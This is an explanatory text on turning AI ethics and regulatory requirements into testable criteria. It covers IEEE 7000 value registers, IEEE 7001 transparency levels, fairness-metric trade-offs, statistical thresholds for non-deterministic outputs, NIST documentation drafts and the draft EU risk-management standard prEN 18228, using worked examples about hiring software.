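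Some requirements need no programming. A help button in the shop's app is useless unless the shop hires enough staff to answer the calls. All five sample requirements for equality in the telemedicine case were organisational. For example, the start-up's plan depended on finding specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price.

### Finding threats and choosing controls

For each requirement that needs technical work, the team looks for threats, meaning anything that could stop the system from meeting it, and designs a control for each threat. Most requirements get a fairly light analysis, but the team does a more thorough one when a failure could harm someone's life or health, or breach an important law. Privacy in the telemedicine case needs the thorough analysis because the GDPR treats health data as sensitive and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide income.

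In the thorough version, the team asks what would happen to each stakeholder if the system failed to meet the requirement. It then judges whether each threat is realistic, because nobody can calculate the probability of most social harms. The more serious the possible damage, the stronger the control should be, and the team records any remaining risk.

The sources do not work out threats and controls for informed consent, so those in the table are invented. The first and third build on facts from the telemedicine case.

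| Threat to the 90-in-100 requirement | Control |
|---|---|
| The patient reads little German. | Offer the screen in the languages patients most often need, and test each version separately. |
| A patient in pain accepts without reading. | Show a few short points instead of the full policy, and ask a question about them before the call. |
| The video supplier starts keeping recordings, so the text is no longer true. | Require notice of changes in the contract, and ask patients for consent again after any change. |
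| A later redesign hides the list of recipients behind a link. | Block the release of a new consent screen until it passes the same test. |

Developers add the chosen controls to their plans alongside ordinary features. The third control depends on the supplier accepting a new contract term, and the start-up's suppliers had shown no sign that they would accept one.

### Keeping a value register

The team records the whole chain in a Value Register with numbered entries. If privacy were core value 4 and informed consent its second quality, the requirement above could be 4.2.1. A new developer who wondered why patients must answer a question before a call could trace that control back through the threat and the requirement to privacy. After launch, the team adds values that nobody foresaw and checks whether the expected benefits have appeared.

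The register should also record who took part, who disagreed, which executives signed the priorities and which engineers accepted the risks. Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software used to cheat on emissions tests. They add that if nobody wants to sign a decision, the team should probably rethink it.

They go further and call the register objective proof that the engineers intended to do good. It is useful evidence of who decided what. But a company could fill in a register to satisfy a customer, and even sincere engineers can choose a control that doesn't work.

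### What the case studies measured

According to the notices at the front of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, IEEE does not test the soundness of the judgements in its standards. Most of the evidence for the method comes from Spiekermann, Winkler and their colleagues. In three case studies from their 2022 paper, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. The telemedicine start-up had listed only 12 values itself, while innovation management students found 63 positive values that its platform could promote and 54 ways in which it could violate values.

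The "stakeholders" in these figures were also students. According to the telemedicine report, members of a master's class imagined the views of patients, doctors and others after the real chief executive had presented the business plan. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) describes the experiment more fully. Of the 71 master's students involved, 12 worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine system. All had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then wrote a conventional product roadmap, a plan of the features a product should get over time. Several weeks later they had six hours on the three moral theories and answered the three questions about the same product.

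| Product | New value ideas from the roadmap | Further value ideas from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Courier app | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Smart teddy bear | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| Telemedicine system | 7.7 | 18.9 |

These are averages per participant, except for the telemedicine figures, which are per team. Each participant or team also identified about ten possible adverse effects on average using the ethical questions, and none using the roadmaps.

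Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so some of the extra ideas may have come from thinking about the product again. The researchers partly dealt with this by not counting ideas that a participant had already had. A bigger problem is that the roadmap task was about technology, competitors and users' needs, while the utilitarian question explicitly required participants to look for harms. The result mainly shows that people find harms when someone asks them to look. That could be useful to a company that has never asked, but the study doesn't show that using three moral theories works better than just asking what could go wrong.

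There is better evidence for using several questions rather than one. The utilitarian question produced the most value ideas, 9.3 on average, but 44 of the 47 virtues participants identified came up under the virtue question. None of the questions produced many ideas about the environment, which accounted for about 1% of the total. The study counted ideas but did not test whether the harms would have happened or whether any control would have prevented them.

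Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people in Africa, is closer to a real test of value-based engineering. According to VDI Nachrichten's *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (2022), the method turned the project from an AI-driven system for recording talent into a community platform for mutual support. In an interview with Spiekermann, Yoma's chief technology officer described an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and said he would definitely use the method again. The method can therefore change a product substantially, but the interview doesn't establish whether the young people were better off.

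There is little evidence from outside the Vienna group. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with Svenja Schröder of msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. The firm used the standard in workshops on new business software with an AI assistant, for Austria's largest private education provider. Schröder said the workshops helped identify risks early and build trust, including with the works council, which represents employees. This suggests that an ordinary consultancy can run the process on an AI project. But Schröder gave no measurements, and both the consultancy and IEEE benefit from favorable reports. The VBE Academy also lists a 2023 study on AI in the German armed forces, but it presents the study as part of its own body of knowledge, so the study is hard to count as independent evidence.

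### Starting too late

A year into its project, the telemedicine start-up received the researchers' findings that a service based on doctors recommending each other could breed rivalry and distrust in the profession. The chief executive didn't want to accept this and spent another year in talks with doctors' associations. When they refused to cooperate, he gave up the idea of ranking doctors.

If this account is fair, the method found a problem that ruined an important part of the business plan, a more impressive result than a long list of values. However, the account comes from the people who gave the warning, and a phone call to one of the associations in the first month might have revealed the same problem.

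Spiekermann and Winkler advise starting before the company has settled the product's purpose. They say the method can also work on existing products, but that the company must be ready to invest heavily and, often, to change the system's architecture. Many AI providers will find this unattractive. A firm that already sells hiring software to hundreds of employers might use the method to improve its explanations to applicants, but it is unlikely to reconsider whether software should rank people at all.

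### Would two teams write the same requirements?

The register makes the process traceable, as Spiekermann and Winkler say, but their claim that it is also replicable is harder to support. Two teams that followed the same steps for the same product could invite different stakeholders, infer different values from their remarks, rank those values differently and choose different thresholds. The method also does not fix the number of core values. A Value Lead can count how often people mention each value, but should also use judgement, because a rarely mentioned value may be more important.

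Bednar and Spiekermann's results suggest that the differences could be large. On average, a value idea from the ethical questions occurred to only about 40% of the participants who worked on that product, compared with 70% for the roadmap. The researchers treat this as a sign of originality, which is useful to a company looking for new ideas, but people expect a standard to produce similar results from similar inputs. Combining many stakeholders' answers would help, since a large group is less likely than one person to miss something.

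Sorting the answers adds more variation. Two coders independently labelled the ideas about the courier app and the teddy bear, using the same category system. Their agreement on the full data was 0.65 for the app and 0.69 for the bear, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then settled their differences by discussion. Value Leads at two companies would have neither a shared category system nor such a discussion, so they would probably agree less.

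Having stakeholders check the Value Lead's clusters and using the law to fill in missing qualities should reduce the differences. Two teams working on privacy would both consult the GDPR and would probably both arrive at informed consent. No comparable text exists for patience or human contact, which also came up in the case studies. Differences in context are a good reason for a telemedicine service and a teddy bear to have different requirements, but not for two nearly identical telemedicine services to have them. A hospital choosing between two such services could learn that both had followed IEEE 7000 and still not know whether patients understood either consent screen. It would have to ask to see the registers, where one company might have written "90 of 100 patients" and the other "appropriate".

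## Turning requirements into tests and thresholds

A tester can check the invented requirement for the telemedicine consent screen because it has four parts, all of which are missing from "Patients shall receive appropriate information." The first is the property being tested, which is whether a patient can name everyone who will receive their health data. The second is the method, in which 100 patients without legal or medical training read the screen once and are then asked for those names. The third is a threshold of 90 correct answers. The fourth is repeatability, meaning that a second tester with another 100 patients should get roughly the same result.

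NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a planned standard on evaluating AI defines testing similarly, as determining one or more measurable characteristics by following a specified, repeatable procedure. Testing is only one way to evaluate a system, alongside methods such as user interviews, and NIST warns that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria. The outline also distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. For example, hiring software could pass every test in its specification and still not meet a particular employer's needs.

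### Levels of transparency

Transparency is the most common principle in AI ethics, appearing in 73 of the 84 sets of guidelines in a survey cited by *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). The guidelines define it differently and often vaguely, so it doesn't look like something a laboratory could measure. The paper describes the draft that became IEEE 7001-2021. That draft defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

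Since a child's parent and an accident investigator need different information, the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the finished standard keeps five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The paper gives shortened versions of two of the draft scales, as they apply to robots:

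| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances. | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident. |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation. | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the robot's moving parts, with dates and times. |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions. |
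| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if … ?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions. |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log. |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but a maker can give users the simulation instead of the ordinary manual. At every level, the assessor only has to decide whether the feature is demonstrably there, which makes it much easier for two assessors to agree than if each had to score the robot's transparency. The working group put features that well-designed systems already had, or could easily add, at level 1 and made the later levels progressively harder.

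The paper's worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that talks through an online chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and crawls. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might believe the bear cared for them, and that an accident would be almost impossible to investigate without a log. Winfield and colleagues assume that the maker has added a log, and then assess the bear for each group. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual covering risks such as addiction and over-trust, and the family gets an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a toy safety certificate and the maker can show how it validated the system, for investigators because of the log, and for lawyers because they can consult the risk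 assessment.

If the bear then says something that terrifies a child, a level 2 log should help an investigator establish what the bear heard and did, but the maker doesn't have to record the reasons for the bear's decisions until level 4. The announcement has a different weakness, because a small child could hear "I am a robot" every morning and still believe that the bear loves them. The test of the consent screen checks whether people understand the screen, but for the announcement the assessor checks only whether the bear makes it.

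The draft also doesn't specify which levels a product needs. A system conforms if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot could qualify with only an adequate manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want companies to report the result for every group. They recommend choosing the levels with an ethical risk assessment. In their second example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners decides before designing the robot that level 3 is enough for investigators, because the robot will have few behaviours and won't learn. If the maker writes down this reason, a hospital can challenge it, but the maker still chooses which level its product must reach.

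In 2021, robots that could answer "why" and "what if" questions were beyond the state of the art. A toy that uses a current language model can easily produce fluent answers to both, so testing whether the feature exists is now much less informative. The toy's answer may not give the real cause of what it did. The definition requires honesty, but an assessor would need a separate test to check it. Explanations can also do harm, since the paper cites a study in which they made people over-confident in a model.

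If the scales were applied to hiring software, a recruiter would count as a user and a rejected applicant probably as a member of the general public. The levels for the general public begin with the system identifying itself as a machine and go on to information about the data it records. The software could therefore score well on the users' scale by explaining each rejection to the recruiter, while the applicant gets no explanation.

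### Choosing a fairness metric

Suppose the hiring software sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject", and that someone can establish later who was actually qualified. Three common measures describe its mistakes:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software recommends for interview.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
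- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.

A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the FNR, while an employer who doesn't want to waste time interviewing unqualified applicants cares about the PPV. The FPR is the share of unqualified applicants the software selects. It would matter far more if the software were looking for fraud, because each false positive would then be an innocent person under suspicion.

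It seems reasonable to ask for all three to be the same for men and women, or for any two groups. Usually this is impossible. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. The software recommends a fraction 1 − FNR of these people. For each of them, it also recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which is one for every four if the PPV is 0.8. Dividing the number of unqualified people it recommends by the number of unqualified people in the group gives the FPR:

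FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in a paper on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It means that if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ. Here is an example with 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
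| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The provider could remove this gap only by creating another. To lower group A's FPR to 0.05 without changing its PPV, the software would have to reject 400 of the 500 qualified people in the group. To raise group B's FPR to 0.20 without changing its FNR, it would have to recommend 160 unqualified people along with the 160 qualified ones. Group B's PPV would then fall to 0.5, and employers might learn to distrust recommendations of people from that group.

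The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software never recommends an unqualified person. It is less serious when the base rates are close. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the FPRs would be 0.20 and about 0.16. A standard could tolerate a gap of that size, but someone would have to decide how large a gap to allow.

The base rates may be unreliable. If "qualified" means that managers gave similar people good ratings in the past, and those managers underrated group B, then part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 comes from their prejudice. Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so the FNR is hard to measure. A usable fairness test therefore has to specify which error rates to compare, who counts as qualified, and where that information comes from.

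A standard on bias must either specify a metric or leave the choice to someone else. The main international document, ISO/IEC TR 24027 from 2021, describes several metrics, including equal error rates and equal selection rates, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers ways to reduce unwanted bias in machine learning. Under the scope that ETUC described in December 2025, JTC 21's planned standard on bias would leave much of the choice to providers and deployers. If the finished standard keeps this approach, one provider could aim for equal positive predictive values and a competitor for equal false positive rates, and both might conform despite treating the same applicants quite differently.

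Standards bodies have a reasonable case for leaving the choice of metric open, because the harm from each kind of error depends on what the system does. Bisconti and Galisai also argue that bias needs tests based on realistic scenarios rather than a single score. But a standard that doesn't choose a metric could still require providers to name theirs before testing and to publish the other error rates for each group. Employers and applicants could then at least see what the provider had given up by choosing that metric.

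### When the same input gives different outputs

Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the hiring software uses a language model to summarise CVs, and a standard requires at least 95% of summaries to mention every degree the applicant holds. A laboratory runs the software 200 times and gets 190 correct summaries, which is exactly 95%.

The software passes, but the result is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The interval here is roughly 92% to 98% by the usual approximation. If the software's true rate were exactly 95%, it would get 190 or more summaries right in only about 58% of such tests, so a second laboratory could run the test correctly and still fail the same product.

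Worse software can also pass by luck. A system with a true rate of 93% would pass about one time in six. If its maker could run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about 60%.

A stricter standard could require the whole interval to be above 95%. By the same approximation, the software would then need 195 correct summaries out of 200. Software with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass only about 6% of the time, but software with a true rate of 97%, which is good enough, would fail more than half the time. More runs reduce both kinds of mistake. With 1,900 correct summaries out of 2,000, the interval narrows to about 94% to 96%, though the test costs ten times as much to run. A requirement of "95%" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the number of runs, whether the maker can try again, and whether the measured rate or the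 whole interval has to clear the threshold.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. The laboratory would fix as much as possible to get a baseline, then make deliberate changes, such as rewording the instructions or adding noise to the input, and measure how much the results change. They argue that reproducibility can't mean identical outputs. A laboratory can sometimes get identical outputs by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but these conditions often don't match real use, where the load on the system varies and the provider keeps updating the model.

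Under this approach, two laboratories could get quite different summaries of the same CV, as long as both found that the system left out degrees about equally often. Laboratories would report confidence intervals for safety-relevant results, and how much their results varied between runs and between hardware set-ups. Providers would also supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders could easily rerun the tests. Bisconti and Galisai don't say how much variation is acceptable, which would need its own threshold.

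The choice of CVs for the 200 runs also matters. If the laboratory used the same CV every time, it learned very little about how the software handles others. NIST covered this problem in a 2026 publication on statistical models. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different kinds of performance or misjudge the uncertainty. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the publication separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. An employer needs the second kind, because the software will mostly read CVs that weren't in the test. If all the test CVs came from recent graduates, even a narrow interval wouldn't show how accurate the software is for other applicants.

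NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance for language model benchmarks, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, and advises organisations not to generalise a benchmark result beyond what it covers.

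Making a test easy to repeat can also make it easier to cheat. If a laboratory publishes its test questions, anyone can rerun the test, but the questions may also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 using datasets that developers can't see. This protects the score, but outsiders have to trust NIST to have chosen good questions and marked the answers correctly.

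A passing test result also becomes outdated when the system or its use changes. The provider might replace the language model a week after the test, or employers might start using the software for jobs that attract very different CVs. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically, and which changes require formal reassessment. Repeating every test after every update could be prohibitively expensive.

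### General methods and sector thresholds

A test needs a threshold, and the right one depends on what the system is for. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool. They conclude that general AI standards can't set performance thresholds that suit every use. Instead, general standards should define families of tests, and separate documents called profiles should set the thresholds for each sector.

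Their main example is software that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. The general standard would specify how to test whether the software copes with unfamiliar data and whether its confidence estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients it rates as 80% likely to have a condition do have it. The clinical profile would then set a minimum sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR) for stated ranges of prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. It would also require the estimates to stay calibrated across specified demographic groups. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different thresholds.

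This would let laboratories reuse their tools and expertise, and let people who know the sector choose the threshold. It would also settle part of the fairness problem, because requiring calibration across groups means choosing a specific fairness metric. Like equal positive predictive values, calibration can conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ, so whoever writes a clinical profile would have to be willing to defend that choice.

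This arrangement is weak where nobody has written a profile, because the provider would get a method from the general standard but would choose the threshold itself. Hiring is a likely gap, since employers in every sector hire and no single industry is responsible for it. The arrangement also needs assessors who understand both layers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology might each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard.

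### What NIST's drafts require

NIST's draft documentation templates, published in July 2026, use a similar structure. They are the more advanced of its two zero drafts, which are texts it prepares for standards bodies to take over. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out one template for datasets and one for models, each with a short list of fields. A reviewer can assess whether a document conforms by checking that it has the required fields and that they contain the right information.

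The basic model template has eight fields. The only required field must contain enough information to identify the model. A field on how the organisation governed the model's development is recommended, and the other six, including intended use, training and evaluation, are optional. A provider could therefore publish a document that conforms to the template without reporting any test results. Any results it does include must go in the evaluation field, which makes them easier to find and compare.

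Annex A contains a more demanding "default profile", which a provider can choose to follow instead. This is how it treats the kinds of evidence that matter for the hiring software:

| Information about the model | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|
| Short description of the model | Required |
| Evaluation methods and results | Recommended |
| Analysis of performance, including results broken down into parts | Optional |
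| Performance under attack or with unfamiliar data | Optional |
| Stability of results, including confidence intervals | Optional |
| Risk and impact analysis | Recommended if the public record links this model or similar ones to harm |

Error rates for each group of applicants would fit in the optional row on performance. Confidence intervals are also optional, although Amironesei and Dunietz note that they help readers judge whether a performance claim is stable enough to support a decision to use the model. The profile has stricter requirements for datasets. The document must include a risk analysis if the public record links the dataset or similar ones to harm. If the dataset has a defined task, the document must also describe how the provider checked that the data suits that task. However, a model provider can relax these requirements for its training data if it doesn't have the information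 or can't reveal it.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the basic templates loose to suit any organisation, sector or type of model. Anyone can write a further profile, which can make optional fields required but can't weaken the basic template. A group of employers and unions could write a profile for hiring that requires error rates by group, with confidence intervals. A certification scheme could insist on fields that a profile only recommends. A provider that claims to conform has to say whether it means the basic template or a particular profile, so a careful buyer could tell the difference.

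The draft covers datasets and models but leaves out complete AI systems, which NIST considers less ready for standards. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, had already objected to this when NIST published an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that researchers had already developed several frameworks for documenting systems. In the hiring software, for example, the model might only produce a score, while a separate setting determines the score needed for an interview. Changing that setting changes the FPR and the FNR without changing the model. NIST kept the exclusion in the July draft, citing a lack of literature to build on, but asked reviewers how it might widen the scope. It took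 comments until 16 September 2026, and the next version may be the final one.

The second zero draft, on testing, is further behind. At the end of July 2026, NIST still offered only the outline from the previous year. The outline proposes shared definitions and a framework that helps an organisation set objectives, derive requirements from them and select suitable methods. An appendix would summarise current methods, but the standard wouldn't prescribe any of them in detail, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST also expects many results to be probabilistic and wants the people who receive them to understand this.

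In August 2026, NIST published another draft on testing, separate from the zero drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for combining several tests into a customised assessment. An employer could use it to design a demanding trial of the hiring software for its own vacancies. But another employer would probably design a different trial, so an applicant couldn't simply compare the results to find out which of two products makes fewer mistakes.

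## Managing risk when the standard sets no acceptable level

A laboratory can measure how often hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but someone still has to decide whether that error rate is low enough to sell the product. In the EU, the draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), is meant to guide this decision for high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. JTC 21 sent the draft to public enquiry in May 2026.

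The scope of the draft standard leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". These criteria are the rules a provider uses to decide whether a residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is low enough. "Objective" presumably means that two people who apply a rule to the same data get the same answer. Under that reading, a limit of one harm per million uses would be objective, and so would a limit of five hundred per million.

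### The medical-device model

The sentence comes from the scope of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices (*Medical devices*, 2019), with only "manufacturers" changed to "providers". The AI draft also follows nearly the same sequence of steps as ISO 14971 and adds a clause on testing.

JTC 21 adopted this sentence later. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and the IEC because of the specific European context, and set up a separate group on risk acceptability. According to ETUC in February 2026, the scope still covered methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. A revised scope was then awaiting approval, and the version that went to enquiry includes the ISO 14971 sentence and no longer covers those methods.

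### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The provider first describes the system's intended purpose. Under the draft, this purpose is defined by the provider's sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If the maker of the hiring software designed it for office jobs but advertises it "for every vacancy", the maker has to consider warehouse jobs too.

The provider then looks for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental and can involve other AI systems. A recruiter might read only the top 20 applications and reject the rest, or applicants might use chatbots to rewrite their CVs in ways that confuse the ranking.

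The provider next identifies hazards, or potential sources of harm. Suppose the software has learned to treat a gap in employment as a sign of poor performance. The risk scenario is the chain of events through which this hazard could lead to harm, such as a qualified applicant mentioning a year off for cancer treatment. The hazardous situation arises when an employer relies on the ranking to decide whom to interview, which exposes the applicant to the hazard. The harm is a rejection because of illness. Separating these stages helps the provider see where it could intervene to prevent the harm.

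The provider also has to consider vulnerable groups. The definition in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page with a long extract from the draft, can cover people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood. Someone who has just lost a job could count as vulnerable, even if they would not have a year earlier.

### Estimating and evaluating the risk

The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Severity doesn't have to be expressed as a number. The probability depends partly on whether people can avoid or limit the harm, so a rejected applicant who can easily ask for a review faces a lower risk than one who can't.

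According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, makers of ordinary products usually define levels of severity and likelihood, then plot each risk on a grid, typically three by three or five by five. The grid helps them decide which risks to deal with first, but it can hide the effect of scale. A harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 uses sounds rare, so a provider might put it in the lowest likelihood row even if the software handles millions of applications.

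The provider evaluates a risk by comparing the estimate with its own criteria. The draft has separate clauses on the management policy for setting these criteria, the process for setting and updating them, and the criteria for the system's overall risk. An assessor could therefore fault a provider that has no criteria or can't explain how it chose them, but would find it much harder to fault one that followed the process and set lenient criteria.

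### Testing for rare harms

Testing shows whether the estimates are right. The AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which makes it harder to change a threshold after a bad result. The draft has clauses on test plans, test reports and temporary trials in real conditions. A provider could, for example, run the hiring software alongside recruiters for a month without showing them its rankings.

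Rare harms are difficult to test for. If a tester runs *n* representative, independent trials and sees no harm, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials with no harm, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million. The 200 CVs in the earlier example are far too few to test for a harm this rare.

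A provider can learn more from tests that target a known hazard. It could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a one-year gap and count how often the gap changes the result. To estimate the number of harms from that rate, the provider also needs to estimate how many real applicants have gaps, and an error in that estimate will make the estimated number of harms wrong too.

### Choosing controls in the right order

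Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must also mitigate and control the risks they can't eliminate. They must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 implies that safe design comes before protective measures, because its second item applies only to risks that providers can't eliminate. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by VDE, a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, finds no order of priority in Article 9. It attributes the ranking to standards such as EN 18228, which put safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training.

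For the employment gap, the three levels could look like this:

| Level | Control in the hiring software | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Remove gaps from the information the model uses to rank applicants. | The model infers the gap from an applicant's age and total experience. |
| Protection | Prevent the software from rejecting anyone with a gap until a recruiter has read the CV. | The recruiter is in a hurry and confirms the ranking. |
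| Information | Warn employers in the instructions that rankings are unreliable for people with gaps. | Nobody reads the warning. |

Design comes first because it protects every applicant without anyone having to notice a problem or remember a rule. Protective measures come second because they depend on a mechanism working at the right moment, and often on a person too (another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight). Information comes last because its effect depends entirely on what employers do with it. This order also prevents a provider from leaving a known fault in the product and relying on a warning in the manual.

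The order doesn't set how much the provider should spend at each level. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, by Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), criticised the original proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, that phrase could oblige a provider to keep spending as long as any improvement was possible. The paper called the requirement unworkable, especially if authorities interpreted it narrowly, and argued for a test of reasonableness. The final Act's "technically feasible" is narrower, but it still sets no point at which further improvement is too expensive.

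*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes an established principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company normally keeps reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That gives the provider a reason to stop, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the harm to an applicant who is wrongly rejected.

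### Ten harms, or one

Suppose, for illustration, that employers use the hiring software one million times a year, and that in 1 of every 100,000 uses it rejects a qualified applicant because of an illness. That is ten cases a year. A control that removes 90% of them leaves one a year, and the draft does not specify whether that is acceptable.

Expected harms before the control = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 a year

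Expected harms after the control = 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 a year

The provider has made the software ten times safer in this respect. The draft doesn't specify whether one such harm a year is acceptable, so the answer depends on the provider's own criterion. Here are three that it could choose, with the results if use later grows to ten million a year and the rate stays the same:

| Provider's criterion | 1 million uses | 10 million uses |
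|---|---|---|
| At most 1 harm per 500,000 uses | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| At most 1 expected harm a year | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| No expected harms | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

All three criteria are objective, and anyone could check the arithmetic. A provider that expects to grow has a good reason to choose the first, because it sets no limit on the total number of people harmed. A provider that chose the third could probably never sell its product.

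The provider also has to evaluate the overall residual risk. If the software had 20 hazards like this one, each could pass the second criterion on its own while together they harmed 20 people a year. Adding up harms of different kinds is harder, because there is no obvious way to add a leaked medical history to a lost job.

VDE notes that a provider may not put a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the provider documents it and describes it in the instructions for use. Employers would learn about the one expected harm this way, but applicants probably would not, because they don't receive the instructions.

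### Monitoring after release

After release, the provider collects and reviews information about the system in use and acts on what it finds. Its estimates may have been wrong, or employers may be using the software in ways nobody foresaw.

When harms are rare, it is hard to tell whether a control keeps them to the level the provider accepted. If harms occur independently and average one a year, about 37% of years will have none and about 8% will have three or more. If the true average were two, twice what the provider had accepted, about 14% of years would still have none. One year without harms is therefore weak evidence that the control works. The provider will also never hear about many harms, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

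The provider's criteria can also conflict with the draft's definition of a serious incident, which comes from the AI Act and includes any breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A single rejection because of illness could break discrimination law. The provider might therefore decide before release that one such harm a year is acceptable, then have to treat it as a serious incident when it happens.

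### When the harm is to a right

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) pointed out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, had never before been used to demonstrate compliance with fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) for a similar observation and adds that this part of the work will be new to the bodies that assess conformity.

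The draft brings rights into the medical-device process by extending the definition of harm. Harm can be damage to someone's health or an "interference" with a fundamental right. Interference means weakening the protection the right provides, even if this causes no loss and the person doesn't know about it. The draft's example is covert surveillance, which can interfere with privacy.

Counting interferences with privacy as harms can greatly change the calculation. Suppose hiring software infers from gaps in CVs which applicants have been ill, and records its guesses without their consent. The provider finds ten harms in a million uses if it counts only wrongful rejections, but there could be tens of thousands if each recorded guess is an interference with privacy. A control that prevents 90% of the wrongful rejections might not prevent any of the guesses.

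Rights also differ in how far anyone may limit them. Under the draft's definitions, nobody may limit an absolute right, even in a state of emergency. The ban on torture is the standard example. The law permits interference with a qualified right, such as privacy, under conditions that, in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, include a basis in law, necessity and proportionality. A low rate of interference alone doesn't satisfy these conditions. If a provider had no good reason to record guesses about applicants' health, recording them for only 50 people would still be unjustified.

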